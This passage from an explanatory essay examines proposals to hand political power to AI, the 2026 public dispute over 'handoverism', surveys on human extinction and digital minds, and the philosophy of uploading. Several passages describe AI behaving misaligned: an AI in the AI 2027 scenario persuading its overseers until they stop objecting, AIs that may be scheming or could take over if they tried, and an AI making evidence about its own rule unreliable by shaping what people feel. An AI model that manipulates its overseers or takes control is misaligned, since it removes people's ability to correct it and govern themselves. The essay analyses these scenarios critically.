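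1. **Kemalist AI.** Would-be dictators today need workers to keep the economy running and soldiers to obey them, and both can refuse. Once AI replaces them, whoever commands it can seize power. If the president, the speaker of the House and the joint chiefs all had to approve every order, they could still seize power together. Alexander would therefore make AI soldiers loyal to democracy itself. Humans keep elections, offices and lawmaking, but lose the last word on the use of force.
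2. **President Claude.** A constitutional amendment lets an AI stand for president. Alexander imagines a 2028 ballot with four well-known politicians and a perfectly aligned Claude 10, which cannot lie and whose policies are closer to yours than any of theirs. Humans keep the vote, and presumably the chance to choose someone else next time.
3. **Parliament of Angels.** Each citizen trains an AI on their political views, perhaps by writing essays or answering a questionnaire. It negotiates with everyone else's AIs and votes as its citizen would with more intelligence, information and time. Humans keep the right to override it and vote directly.
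4. **Night Watchman.** Political philosophers use this name for a state that protects people from violence, theft and fraud and does nothing else. An AI in that role would leave humans to settle everything else among themselves. They would presumably be unable to dismiss it, which would explain why the proposal ranks above the parliament.
5. **God.** People build a godlike AI, satisfy themselves that it is fully aligned, and ask it to arrange the world as it sees fit. They keep whatever it thinks they should have.

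Even the weakest proposal lets machines make some political decisions. Its name refers to Kemal Atatürk, whose secular republic the Turkish army long claimed to guard. The army removed several elected governments while claiming that role. AI soldiers loyal to democracy would likewise have to judge when a president had stopped being democratic.

### Trusting an AI and letting it decide

In *Types of Handoff to AIs* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, the forecaster behind the scenario *AI 2027*, distinguishes handing over trust from handing over decisions. People hand over trust once an AI could take over if it tried, so they depend on it not trying. They hand over decisions once the AI makes them by itself, or once humans approve its choices only as a formality.

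Kokotajlo says a ruler who has handed over decisions is like a child king with a grand vizier. The king's word is law, but anyone who wants to know whether the kingdom will invade its neighbour should study the vizier. In *AI 2027*, an American superintelligence negotiates a complex treaty with its Chinese counterpart. A human committee has full authority to object, but its members have learned not to, because whenever they objected in the past, the AI patiently explained why they were wrong and they came to agree.

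An AI can deserve trust and still be the wrong choice to make decisions. A candidate for chief executive of a charity might never lie to the board or resist dismissal, but have an appetite for risk that would ruin the charity. Alexander's AI army, by contrast, would decide very little in a normal year, but people would have to trust it completely because it could overthrow the government at any time.

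Kokotajlo thinks it might be reasonable to hand over trust to AIs if the alternatives were worse. For example, an arms race might be about to turn into a world war, or the United States and China might be able to rely on AIs, but not on each other, to keep a treaty. He expects powerful people to hand over trust too early, while the AIs may still be scheming, and decisions too late, keeping a human in the loop who mostly gets in the way.

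One commenter found the idea of handing over trust too vague to be useful. All of a company's employees could wreck it if they acted together, but we would not usually say that the shareholders had handed them trust. The commenter would rather ask how much oversight there is and how many different AIs check one another. This seems a better measure of the danger, since Alexander's army would be less alarming if it consisted of several systems from rival makers. Another commenter pointed out that a president who makes every decision himself, but bases them on an AI's briefings, may have handed over more than he realises.

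### Whether people could take control back

The AIs might return power voluntarily. *three thoughts on civilisational handoff*, a 2026 essay, suggests that they might conclude that humans had exaggerated the emergency that led to the handover. They might also finish a limited job, such as stopping a rogue superintelligence or preventing coups, and then step back. Or they might find that they could do no more without becoming more intelligent, and that they could not guarantee they would remain trustworthy if they did. The essay therefore favours keeping human institutions in place. In the meantime, humans would advise the AIs on subjects like philosophy and explain their own values to them.

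A commenter replied that institutions can formally survive after the people in them have forgotten how to govern. Reviewing other people's plans does not teach officials to make their own, and their reviews may still sound competent long after the skill has gone. Forty years after a handover, hardly anyone who had run a ministry without AI would still be working. If the AI governed well, the problem would get worse, because no failures would reveal what people had lost, and keeping thousands of officials in practice would look like a waste of money.

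In all of the essay's examples, the AIs choose whether to give power back. The possibility that they will is some comfort, but until they do, humans are not in control.

### Consent and the lack of a better plan

In *Handing over humanity* (2026), the scientist and writer Ruxandra Teslo describes an employee of a big AI company who told her that permanent rule by an AI God was not his preferred outcome, but that it was better than everyone dying and he could see no other option once superintelligence existed. Teslo asks what democracy would mean in such a world, and at what point most of humanity would have consented to it. She also doubts that anyone could establish that a godlike AI was benevolent, and sees no satisfying answer to how people would stay useful to one another once AI did all the work.

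Her point about consent is strong against the godlike AI, because a few companies might install it, and weaker against the AI president, because voters would have to elect it. But even a unanimous vote today could not give consent on behalf of people born in 2200. Constitutions also bind later generations, but those generations can amend them.

Parekh reports that Teslo estimates 30 to 40 per cent of the AI safety community outside the laboratories hold some version of handoverism, with a higher share among people in core roles inside them. The estimate is an impression from conversations, and it includes both people who welcome a handover and people who are resigned to it. Teslo says she told a *New York Times* reporter that some people in the industry want an external force to stop them because they feel they cannot stop on their own.

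Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, calls this resignation the "silent consensus". He said in a Harvard lecture that people share it because they think the outcome is inevitable, not because they think it is good, according to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026). In OpenAI's *The Silent Consensus*, an essay adapted from the lecture, he speaks only for himself and worries that market competition could end human primacy without anyone choosing that.

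Ball answers with an attitude he calls "human chauvinism". He argues that because humans built civilisation, the conversation should remain a human one even if AI systems join it. The Harvard Salient's *Dean Ball and the “Human Chauvinism” Trap of AI* objects that he makes this sound unappealing, because his main proposals are restrictions. By its account, he would limit information about AI to a trusted few and perhaps nationalise the industry. If that is a fair summary, most people might have little say over AI under his plan too.

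Boaz Barak's plan for keeping humans in control through AI monitoring requires aligned AIs to stay ahead of misaligned ones and use that lead to keep them too weak to endanger the world. He admits that this will not work on the present path. It would need a cap on the speed of progress, and he does not know a good way to set one. Jan Leike, who works on alignment at Anthropic, has also disavowed the silent consensus.

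Mowshowitz, who would rather nobody built superintelligence, wrote in December 2026 that the laboratories have no better plan than handing over control to AI. He thinks most of their leaders know that people do not want this. In his account, the laboratories gradually improve alignment and monitoring, speak vaguely about democracy, and hope that wiser AIs will help work out the rest. Barak largely concedes the criticism. It also applies to Alexander, whose strongest proposal starts only after someone has solved the hardest problem, which is building a godlike AI that is fully aligned and knowing that it is.

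Other critics reject the idea of a single AI ruler. Teslo treats *AI 2040*, a scenario by members of the AI safety community, as the most concrete account of a handover. *Machine god metaphors eat your brain* describes its hopeful version, in which governments delay and tame AI until people have gods as servants and start spreading to nearby galaxies. The essay calls this unconvincing and argues that asking whether machine gods will be good or evil discards the information we most need. Parekh likewise expects billions of AIs working for eight billion people. If he is right, nobody will be able to hand the world to one AI, though people could still hand over many decisions one at a time.

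### The dispute of November 2026

The argument became a public quarrel on 25 November 2026, a week after Anthropic listed on the stock market. In *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, Mills (2026) reported for Axios that some of the company's employees had reached a consensus that humanity would, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. Her sources were unnamed people familiar with internal discussions. She also cited an old company slide, revealed in a lawsuit, that described Anthropic's vision of a better world as a "utopia ruled by god in a box".

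Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied on X the same day. NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'* reports that he called it "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. He wrote that advocates of autocracy have claimed since ancient times that it makes better or faster decisions than democracy. He argued that society should not trade away self-determination even if they were right, and that the same argument "applies word for word against governance by AI". He distinguished governing from particular jobs, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. CIOL's *Dario Amodei Defends Human Control Over AI, Rejects Surrendering Decision-Making to Machines* adds that he wanted a mixture of governments, society, companies and individuals to decide how much to automate those jobs, rather than any single decision-maker.

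The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) noted that Anthropic's chief did not address his earlier remarks, several of which Mills had listed. He had said that people would want to turn life-critical decisions over to AI, and that AI systems would one day lead research projects and give humans orders. Those remarks concern jobs, so they are consistent with his denial. A passage in his 2024 essay is harder to reconcile with it. There he sketched an economy in which AIs distribute resources according to what they think makes sense to reward in humans, and deciding who gets what is a large part of governing. However, he offered this as only one possibility and said that the AIs' judgments could derive from human values.

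The slide and the anonymous accounts are reasonable evidence that some people at Anthropic have thought along these lines, but not that the company plans a handover. A spokesperson told Mills that Anthropic trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

Anthropic's competitors had something to gain from the story. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, had written that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI. Sam Altman had said it would be hard to persuade people to accept a cure for cancer if it meant losing all agency, control and voice, according to unwire.hk's *Anthropic CEO 否認要 AI 接管人類意志 批同行自動化路線無異* (2026). Mowshowitz suspects that the "top AI executives" in Mills's article largely meant OpenAI. Ya Libnan's *Anthropic CEO rejects notion that humans should surrender free will to AI* (2026) quotes Amodei accusing unnamed rivals of "vibes-based commercial and political positioning"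 for talking about human control without building anything different. Amodei also had shareholders to reassure, since Anthropic's shares fell below their first-day price on the day he wrote.

Everyone also had a political reason to sound loyal to humanity. Mills reports that some AI leaders fear that talk of turning decisions over to AI is feeding a public backlash. That week Wes Moore, the governor of Maryland, said on an Axios programme that God had given dominion over the Earth to humanity, "not to robots, not to agents".

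Amodei rejected handing over decisions about government, but Kokotajlo's worry about trust remains. Anthropic reported in its listing documents that Claude wrote over 90 per cent of the contributions to the company's code in September, according to unwire.hk. Amodei thinks AI that improves itself may need limits, but he has not said where they should be. Anthropic does not expect it to be safe for Claude to build its successors without meaningful human supervision. A company such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Meta could leave every political decision to humans and still build AIs that could take over if they tried.

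### Whether permanent rule by a good AI would be a catastrophe

Suppose the AI really is benevolent. Everyone is healthy, prosperous and free to live as they like in private, but the AI will rule forever.

Someone who judges futures only by how well people live would not call it a catastrophe to hand control to AI while humans live on, and doing so might even prevent several catastrophes. Alexander thinks that better leaders could have saved many lives, and that if politics keeps getting worse at its recent rate for another fifty years, the result will probably be dictatorship, civil war or some form of annihilation. A single voter among a hundred million almost never changes an election, so each person would give up very little power. According to an essay for Forethought, a research group, without a handover far more beings are likely to be disenfranchised, and more seriously.

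Those who value self-government think people would lose something important even if nobody's life went worse. In *These Parchment Barriers*, Ball writes that no amount of discovery, progress or economic growth would be worth sacrificing long-run individual autonomy. The political philosopher Philip Pettit argues that a slave with a kind master is still not free, because he depends on the master's goodwill. People under a benevolent AI would depend on its goodwill in the same way. Elon Musk compares their position to that of pet Labradors, which mostly live very well.

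Ball's claim is too strong. If AI government would stop millions of children from dying, it would be strange to refuse it anyway. For most of history hardly anybody could vote, and we do not regard all those lives as catastrophes. But a peasant could hope that his descendants would govern themselves, and many of them now do. Permanent AI rule would take away that hope. This seems a serious loss, though not one on the scale of extinction, because people would still have their families, friends and most of what they love.

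Amodei's comparison with autocracy applies to an AI that nobody can remove, but not to an AI president that has to face re-election. Forbidding voters to choose such a president would itself restrict self-government.

Even someone who cares only about welfare has reason to object to handing control to an AI permanently. Suppose that, over the next ten generations, a life is worth 60 points under human government, 80 under a good AI and zero under a bad one. If nobody can remove the AI, the handover is worthwhile only if the AI has more than a 75 per cent chance of being good. If people could recognise a bad AI and remove it after one generation, they would lose 60 points per life for one generation instead of ten, and a chance of about 23 per cent would be enough. The lower threshold does not apply if the AI can hide its faults or if nobody remembers how to govern without it.

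The two sides would also want different evidence. To test the welfare answer, a few towns could try AI government and see whether people lived longer, felt more satisfied and chose to stay. If they became listless because nothing depended on them any more, that would count heavily against it. Defenders of self-government would not be persuaded by contentment, since pets can be content without governing themselves. They would want to see the townspeople overrule the AI on something it considered important, and the AI comply. Stronger evidence would be a town dismissing the AI and managing without it for a few years.

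Kokotajlo's vizier example suggests another test, which is whether an outsider could predict the town's policies better from what the residents wanted or from what the AI wanted. With a well-aligned AI the two predictions would usually match, so the test is informative only where they differ.

An AI could make all of this evidence unreliable by persuading people to feel satisfied or never object. The committee in *AI 2027* stopped objecting because its members always ended up agreeing with the AI. An observer could not tell from their agreement whether the AI had been right every time or only convincing.

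## What surveys and expert panels show

No published poll seems to have asked people what they think of AI replacing humans without killing anyone. Pollsters have asked whether human extinction would be bad, whether digital minds would deserve respect, and whether companies should build superintelligence. Someone could answer all three questions without having an opinion on peaceful replacement.

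The nearest thing to a direct poll is an online questionnaire that accompanied Tegmark's book *Life 3.0*. *Superintelligence survey* (Tegmark, 2017) reports results from the first 14,866 people to answer it, including which of twelve futures they preferred. One future, "Descendants", closely resembles the dying-out case. As *AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017) summarizes it, AIs replace humans but "give us a graceful exit", and we come to see them as worthy heirs, as parents might see a brilliant child. Two others resemble the minority and handover cases. In "Zookeeper", an all-powerful AI keeps some humans around, and they feel like zoo animals. In "Benevolent Dictator", everybody knows that AI runs society, and most people think this is a good thing.

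The questionnaire would be a poor guide to public opinion whatever its totals. People chose to take part, and many had presumably heard of it through the book. In "Descendants," humans are happy with their successors, but whether people would be happy with them is a large part of what a poll would need to find out. A person who thought "Descendants" acceptable but preferred another future would not be counted as accepting it.

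### Extinction with and without killing

In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) came closer to separating how bad people think the deaths would be from how bad they think the loss of humanity would be. They asked 183 Americans whether human extinction would be bad, and 78 per cent said it would. They then used a thought experiment from Derek Parfit to find out why.

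Participants compared three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80 per cent of people, and one that kills everyone. Most ranked them in that order, from best to worst. The researchers then asked those who did whether the difference in badness was greater between the first and second outcomes or between the second and third. The first difference involves far more deaths, but only the second includes the loss of humanity's future. The researchers counted anyone who chose the second difference as finding extinction "uniquely bad".

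They randomly assigned other participants to versions with one change:

- **Zebras.** The catastrophe kills zebras instead of humans.
- **Sterilisation.** It kills nobody, but leaves 80 or 100 per cent of people unable to have children.
- **Reminder.** The text asks participants to consider the long-term consequences, and points out that humanity could recover from the smaller catastrophe.
- **Utopia.** Unless humanity dies out, it has a very long future without war, crime or depression.

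The table shows what percentage found extinction uniquely bad. The last column is for people who said reducing existential risk was their most important cause.

| Version | British adults | US adults | Oxford students | Risk reducers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 23 | 19 | 37 | 86 |
| Zebras | 44 | 35 | – | – |
| Sterilisation | 47 | 29 | – | – |
| Reminder | 50 | 39 | – | – |
| Utopia | 77 | 67 | 77 | 95 |

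The participants were 1,251 British adults, 855 US adults, 196 students and 71 risk reducers, split between the versions. In Britain, the share who found extinction uniquely bad was twice as high when the catastrophe sterilised people instead of killing them. The US difference was in the same direction but smaller, and it narrowly missed statistical significance. In the British and US samples combined, 39 per cent found extinction uniquely bad in the sterilisation version, compared with 22 per cent in the original.

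These percentages leave out everyone who ranked the outcomes in some other order, including 44 of the 252 people in the British sterilisation group. Some probably misread the question, but a few may have thought a world without people would be no worse, and their views would be the most relevant to a study of peaceful replacement. If none of the 44 found extinction uniquely bad, the share who did falls from 47 to 38 per cent.

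People who find extinction uniquely bad only when nobody dies may still think it is worse when everyone is killed. Suppose a woman counts killing everyone as a loss of 100 points, killing 80 per cent as a loss of 80, and the end of humanity's future as a further loss of 40. The gap between no catastrophe and 80 per cent killed is 80 points, and the gap between 80 per cent killed and extinction is 60. The second gap is smaller, so she does not find extinction uniquely bad. Now suppose she counts making everyone infertile as a loss of only 30 points and making 80 per cent infertile as 24, and cares as much about the future as before. The first gap is now 24 points and the second is 46, so she does find extinction uniquely bad, even though the total loss has halved from 140 points to 70.

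The experiment therefore suggests that many people care about humanity's future as well as about the victims, but it doesn't measure how much. Two differences also make the sterilisation version look worse than the dying-out case: the infertility is involuntary, so couples who want children suffer, and no digital minds come afterwards.

The utopia version had the largest effect, which suggests that people, like Shiller, care how good the future would be. But participants also read that extinction would destroy all human knowledge and culture. Their answers could reflect the loss of happiness, culture or humans, and digital minds might preserve the first two.

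Schubert and colleagues also found that people who scored higher on a test of resisting tempting wrong answers were more likely to find extinction uniquely bad. Perhaps more people would come to this view if they thought carefully, but people who do well on such tests differ from others in many ways, which could also explain the result.

### Bad, good or neither

Lucius Caviola worked on both that study and the digital minds panel. In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) later asked the simpler question of whether it would be good, bad or neither if humanity went extinct within 100 years.

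| Sample | Bad | Neither | Good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 185 US adults, July 2022 | 69% | 25% | 6% |
| 143 Chinese adults, February 2023 | 70% | 21% | 9% |
| 251 US adults, March 2024 | 66% | 27% | 7% |

About a third of people did not call extinction bad, even though the question left open the possibility of killing. In the earlier American study, which had no middle option, only 22 per cent said it was not bad. This suggests some people who choose "bad" when they have to pick a side are closer to indifferent.

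Most participants had pictured a catastrophe that caused great suffering and killed everyone, so their answers mainly concern a violent extinction. But Coleman and colleagues also asked separately about painful and painless extinction. On average, people considered both bad, though they thought a painful one would be worse. The reasons they found strongest included the loss of all human progress and our duty to protect future generations. This is the best available evidence that ordinary people object to a world without humans as well as to how it comes about. It is only weak evidence about their views on replacement, because someone who thinks human progress would be lost may be imagining that nobody is left to continue it.

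People can also think extinction is bad without caring a great deal about it. When the researchers asked about extinction by itself, 63 per cent of Americans agreed that reducing the risk should be society's very highest priority. When they asked other Americans to rank eight issues, preventing extinction came sixth on average, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order. Even if most people said that peaceful replacement would be terrible, they might not give up much to prevent it.

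### What people think of digital minds

The Sentience Institute, a research group, has tracked American views of digital minds since 2021 through its Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey. *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey* describes the survey as nationally representative. In the 2023 results, 71 per cent of respondents agreed that sentient AIs would deserve respect, and 38 per cent supported giving them legal rights. But 69 per cent supported banning sentient AI, and 63 per cent supported banning AI smarter than humans. *AI Consciousness and Public Perceptions* (2024) adds that 19 per cent believed some existing AIs were sentient.

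A person can consistently want to ban something and want it treated decently if it exists. Someone might oppose breeding dogs that are bound to suffer and still want a vet to look after them. But how supporters of a ban on sentient AI would view replacement depends heavily on their reasons. Someone who fears that companies would mistreat sentient AIs might be glad that the successors would live well, while someone who fears rivals to humanity would be alarmed. A ban on sentience alone could also make replacement worse if it happened anyway, because the successors would feel nothing.

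*Subjective Experience in AI Systems* compares the views of American adults and AI researchers. The median estimate of the chance that an AI with subjective experience would exist by 2100 was 60 per cent among the public and 70 per cent among researchers. In both groups, more people supported than opposed protecting such AIs' welfare, but support was much weaker than for protecting animals or the environment. People who rank digital minds below animals seem unlikely to want digital minds to replace humans, although the survey didn't include that question.

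There are reasons not to rely heavily on any of these figures. *AI Consciousness and Public Perceptions* notes that a similar Sentience Institute survey, on factory farming, failed to replicate. People easily agree to a ban when the question does not mention what they would have to give up. Opinions about digital minds may also be unusually easy to change. The same paper describes a 2024 experiment by Allen and Caviola in which people talked briefly to a chatbot instructed to persuade them that harming a digital human was as bad as harming an ordinary one. Their moral concern for digital humans rose significantly. A poll taken after people have lived with persuasive AIs for ten years could therefore give very different results.

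### Whether to build superintelligence

Most Americans are wary of superintelligence. The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports a poll of 2,000 US adults taken between 29 September and 5 October 2025. After reading short descriptions of the main terms, 64 per cent said that developers should never build superhuman AI, or should not build it until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. Only 5 per cent wanted it as quickly as possible.

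The institute campaigns for tighter limits on AI, so it had an interest in the result, though it also published its findings on the benefits people hoped for. A bigger problem for the question of replacement is that the 64 per cent includes two very different opinions. People who say "never" may object to superhuman AI whatever it does, while those who say "not until it is safe" might accept almost anything from an AI that had passed safety tests, including help with handing the world to digital successors if humans wanted that.

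The institute reports that "replacement" and "extinction" were among the top reasons for not developing advanced AI. It groups the most popular reasons under extinction, enfeeblement and the concentration of power. Enfeeblement, in which people become dependent and lose their abilities, could happen without violence, so these answers are some evidence that Americans worry about more than being killed. But "replacement" can suggest losing a job as easily as the end of the species.

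*What does the public think about AI?* (Dupont, Ali and colleagues, 2024) reported similar views in May 2024, from an earlier nationally representative survey of American adults for the polling firm Public First. Only 23 per cent thought that trying to create a superintelligence was a good idea, and 44 per cent said they had not known that leading AI companies were trying to. When asked to choose between staying ahead technologically and developing AI responsibly even if other countries such as China took the lead, 43 per cent chose staying ahead and 35 per cent chose responsible development. Many people apparently wanted to stay ahead even though they did not think creating a superintelligence was a good idea.

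Quinnipiac's polls have mostly dealt with everyday matters. In April 2025, 44 per cent of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, while 38 per cent expected the reverse (Quinnipiac University, 2025). In March 2026, Quinnipiac asked who should read medical scans if an AI tool had proved more accurate than a human. Even then, 81 per cent wanted both to read them, 14 per cent wanted only a human, and 3 per cent wanted only the AI (Quinnipiac University, 2026).

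That last result is relevant to the handover case because it separates wanting good decisions from wanting humans to take part in them. In arguing for automating government, Alexander assumes that people will care mainly about the quality of the service. Here almost everybody wanted a person involved even after hearing that the machine was more accurate. But they may not have believed that, or may have thought that two readers would catch more mistakes than one, in which case they were still asking for the best service.

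### What AI researchers expect

AI Impacts, a research group, has run the largest survey of AI researchers on long-term risk. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports answers collected in autumn 2023 from 2,778 people who had recently published in leading venues, about 15 per cent of those contacted. Different groups received different questions, and one group estimated the chance of AI "causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5 per cent and the mean 16 per cent.

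News stories often shorten this to the chance that AI will kill everyone, but the wording covers much more. The dying-out case would count if AI had caused people to stop having children. The minority and handover cases might also count if a respondent thought losing influence was as severe as extinction. Two researchers could both have answered 20 per cent even if one expected a violent takeover and the other expected humans to live comfortably under AI government.

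Small changes in wording also mattered. A second group estimated the chance that human inability to control AI would cause such an outcome. That is only one way it could happen, so it should be no more likely than the outcome in general. Yet the second group's median was 10 per cent, twice the first group's. The mention of losing control may have brought a vivid story to mind.

These are predictions, so a researcher who gave replacement a 50 per cent chance could either dread it or look forward to it. Grace and colleagues also asked how good or bad the effects of human-level AI would be, and gave human extinction as an example of an "extremely bad" outcome. A researcher who agreed with Sutton that giving way to something better would be all right would not have known how to rate that outcome. We therefore cannot tell from the largest survey of AI researchers how many of them are successionists.

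Caviola and Saad's panel has a similar limit, because we can't tell from its members' forecasts which outcomes they would welcome. Someone who expects digital minds to outnumber us soon could see that as a reason to welcome them, regulate them or never build them.

In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used three language models to extract the reasoning of guests on nearly 500 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast. They then compared optimists with pessimists to find where each pair first disagreed. On existential risk, about 40 per cent of the basic disagreements were about cause and effect, 26 per cent were forecasts, and only 11 per cent were about values. For example, the computer scientists Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy disagree about whether anyone can keep advanced AI under control, but both consider human extinction unacceptable.

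This matches the disagreement between Barnett and Yudkowsky, which was also mostly about facts. But the study's main arguments about existential risk concern whether people can control AI, and hardly anyone defends losing control by accident. People who discuss a peaceful and voluntary replacement have already set the question of control aside. Their dispute may be more like the study's debate about AI companions, in which about a third of the disagreements were about values. Guests could agree that a chatbot reduced loneliness and still dispute whether a relationship with it was real, much as people can agree about what a digital mind does and dispute whether it is a real descendant.

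The sample for that debate was too small to rule out chance, and podcast guests are not typical of AI researchers. Speakers also leave many of their values unstated, so Koçak and colleagues had the models infer them. Two human reviewers accepted almost all the extracted arguments in a sample of 30 summaries, but the analysis may still have missed some conflicts of values.

### The claim that 5 to 10 per cent of developers accept replacement

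People sometimes say that 5 to 10 per cent of AI developers would accept the replacement of humanity. The figure seems to come from a social media post by Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher. He recalled that more than 5 per cent of the AI professionals he had talked to about extinction risk had argued that human extinction from AI would be morally acceptable, and that roughly another 5 per cent had argued that it would be good.

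This is an honest report of an impression, but very weak evidence for a percentage. Critch relied on memory, and people tend to remember shocking conversations better than dull ones. He did not choose his acquaintances at random or ask everyone the same question. If he had spoken to 100 people, each group would have contained only about five. "AI professionals" may also include many people who do not develop AI, and some of those who defended extinction may have done so for the sake of argument.

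Even if Critch's figure were accurate, it would be less remarkable than it sounds. Between 6 and 9 per cent of the ordinary adults in Coleman and colleagues' samples called human extinction good, and more than a fifth called it neither good nor bad. Their reasons may have differed from those of AI professionals, and may have included the harm that humans do to other animals. Still, Critch's numbers do not show that AI professionals are more willing than anyone else to see humanity end, although those who build advanced AI, unlike most people, could act on such a view.

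### Country, age and religion

Americans and Chinese, whose countries lead the development of AI, judged extinction almost identically in Coleman's surveys. But the Chinese sample had only 143 people, all from an online panel. Britain is the only other country with comparable results, from the 2019 experiments. Nobody seems to have asked the same questions in India, Nigeria or Brazil.

The evidence on age is mixed and mostly about AI in general. GovAI's *Appendix C*, an analysis of a 2018 survey, shows slightly less support for developing AI among Americans aged 38 to 72 than among younger adults. It also shows slightly more support among men than women, and among graduates than non-graduates. Gallup has since found little difference by age or gender in how Americans expect AI to affect society. Familiarity mattered more. Of the people who used generative AI daily, 71 per cent considered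 it just another technological advance.

Young men stand out for their interest in AI partners, which could affect birth rates. Dupont and colleagues found that about a fifth of Americans were interested in an AI friend or partner, but over 40 per cent of men under 35 were interested in an AI girlfriend or boyfriend. Such interest is very different from deciding not to have children, but if humanity ever died out by choice, changes in how people live would be a better warning than their answers to questions about extinction.

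There is even less evidence on religion. Pew's finding about brain implants suggests that highly religious Americans would also dislike the merger case, but it doesn't cover a last generation that simply had no children.

### A better question

A good poll would fix the facts that earlier ones left open. It might describe the dying-out case like this:

*Over the next 300 years, people everywhere freely choose to have fewer children, and eventually none. Nobody is forced or pressured, and everyone lives a long and comfortable life. When the last human dies of old age, AIs that have feelings and enjoy their lives continue our science and art. Compared with a future in which humans carry on living about as well as they do today, would this be much better, somewhat better, equally good, somewhat worse or much worse?*

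Pollsters could randomly assign people to three groups. The first would read this version, the second would read that the AIs behave in the same way but feel nothing, and the third would read that there are no AIs and the Earth is left to other animals. If the first group were far less troubled than the third, that would suggest people mainly mourn what humans do and enjoy. If all three groups were equally troubled, people would seem to mourn humans themselves. A sample of 1,200, with about 400 people in each group, would give roughly an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of ten percentage points between two groups.

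After respondents read the scenario, researchers should ask them whether anyone in it was forced or killed, and what the AIs felt. Many people will not believe that extinction could be voluntary or that a machine could be happy, so their answers would be about a different future from the one described.

A follow-up could measure how strongly people feel. Schubert and colleagues asked their risk reducers whether they would rather prevent a painless extinction or a catastrophe that kills half of humanity before it recovers. Replacing "painless extinction" with the story above would make people weigh the end of humanity against billions of deaths. Someone might call peaceful replacement much worse than today's world but still choose to prevent the deaths first, and researchers would learn more from both answers than from either alone.

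## Whether uploaded or merged humans count as survivors

A pollster can tell people that nobody dies early in the dying-out case. The merger case is harder to describe fairly, because people disagree about whether anyone in it has died. No biological humans remain, but the minds that are left remember having been those humans. If they are the same people, this is the gentlest of the four cases, but if they aren't, it could involve billions of early deaths.

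### What uploading would involve

Researchers call uploading whole brain emulation. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, describe three stages:

1. **Recording.** While the brain is alive, researchers record how its neurons fire.
2. **Mapping.** After death, they fix the brain with chemicals, cut it into slices often just tens of nanometres thick, and photograph the slices with an electron microscope. AI traces the neurons and their connections, and people correct its mistakes.
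3. **Modelling.** They build a computer model with the same connections, adjust it until it behaves like the recordings, and connect it to a simulated or robotic body.

Researchers have completely mapped the fruit fly's brain. Mapping a young zebrafish's brain now costs roughly $100 per neuron. At that price, mapping the roughly 86 billion neurons in a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion, and human neurons are harder to trace. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* suggests that emulating a human brain is probably a few decades away. Gizmodo's *This survey asked neuroscientists if memories can be extracted from the dead* reports that the median neuroscientist gave about a 40 per cent chance that preserved tissue could be used to emulate a whole brain.

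Zanichelli and colleagues distinguish an emulation, which works the same way as the brain, from a simulation, which only produces similar behaviour. A language model trained on someone's diary would be a simulation. If asked about a childhood memory that was not in the diary, it would probably make up an answer, whereas an emulation would remember or say that it could not. Lavazza and Vilaça's imitative robots would also be simulations, so they are much weaker candidates for survival.

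### Whether the person survives the scan

Suppose doctors destroy Maria's brain while scanning it, and a computer then runs a model built from the scan. The model has her memories, her temper and her plans for the garden. Whether the doctors have killed Maria depends on what makes someone the same person over time.

According to the bodily continuity theory, a person survives only as long as the same living body does, or at least enough of the same brain. If Maria's body was destroyed when she was uploaded on Monday, then she died that day, and the computer is running a very good likeness of her. If everyone on Earth were uploaded this way, eight billion people would die, many of them expecting to survive. Catholic teaching on body and soul suggests a similar conclusion.

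**Psychological continuity.** John Locke argued in the seventeenth century that a person goes wherever their consciousness and memory go. Modern versions of this theory also count intentions, beliefs and character. On this theory Maria has survived, much as she would survive losing a leg, and if everyone uploaded, nobody would have died.

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit argued that it can be an empty question whether a later person is the same as an earlier one. If a club closes and some of its members start another with the same name and rules years later, we can know everything that happened without knowing whether it is the same club. He thought what matters is whether someone will have the earlier person's memories and carry out their plans. On this view, uploading is about as good as ordinary survival, even if the original person has strictly speaking died.

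In *From Carbon to Silicon*, Taveira (2025) imagines that you are dying after a car crash. Doctors can upload your mind to a computer that controls a new body, or attempt a dangerous transplant of your brain into a new body. If you think you need your brain to survive, you should choose the transplant however dangerous it is, because the upload gives you no chance of survival. If you think you survive as long as your psychology does, you should compare the two procedures' odds of success. Taveira argues that people can survive uploading.

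Most philosophers seem less confident. In a 2020 survey, about a thousand of them were asked about replacing someone's brain with a digital emulation, and 54 per cent accepted or leaned towards the view that the person dies. Just over a quarter favoured survival. Yet 44 per cent favoured psychological theories of personal identity, more than any other kind. Some philosophers apparently think that our psychology makes us who we are but doubt that an upload would have it. If computers cannot feel, for instance, Maria's memories might continue without anyone experiencing them.

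People could upload without settling whether they would survive it. If Maria waits until she has died of natural causes, uploading doesn't kill her on any theory of identity. She may wake up, and if she doesn't, she has lost only the fee. If everyone waited, the merger case would at worst resemble the dying-out case, with successors who believed they were us. A healthy 30-year-old who uploads, however, could lose perhaps fifty years of life if the theory they rely on is wrong. But waiting is risky too, because someone with advanced dementia would have much less left to preserve.

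### Copying a person

Suppose a technician starts Maria's model on two machines, so that two minds remember being her. According to a post from the Oxford Uehiro Centre, they cannot both be numerically identical to the original, meaning the same individual, because they would then have to be identical to each other, yet one could die while the other continued. The post compares copying to the splitting of roughly 1 in 200 early embryos into twins, where we might say that two embryos have replaced the original one.

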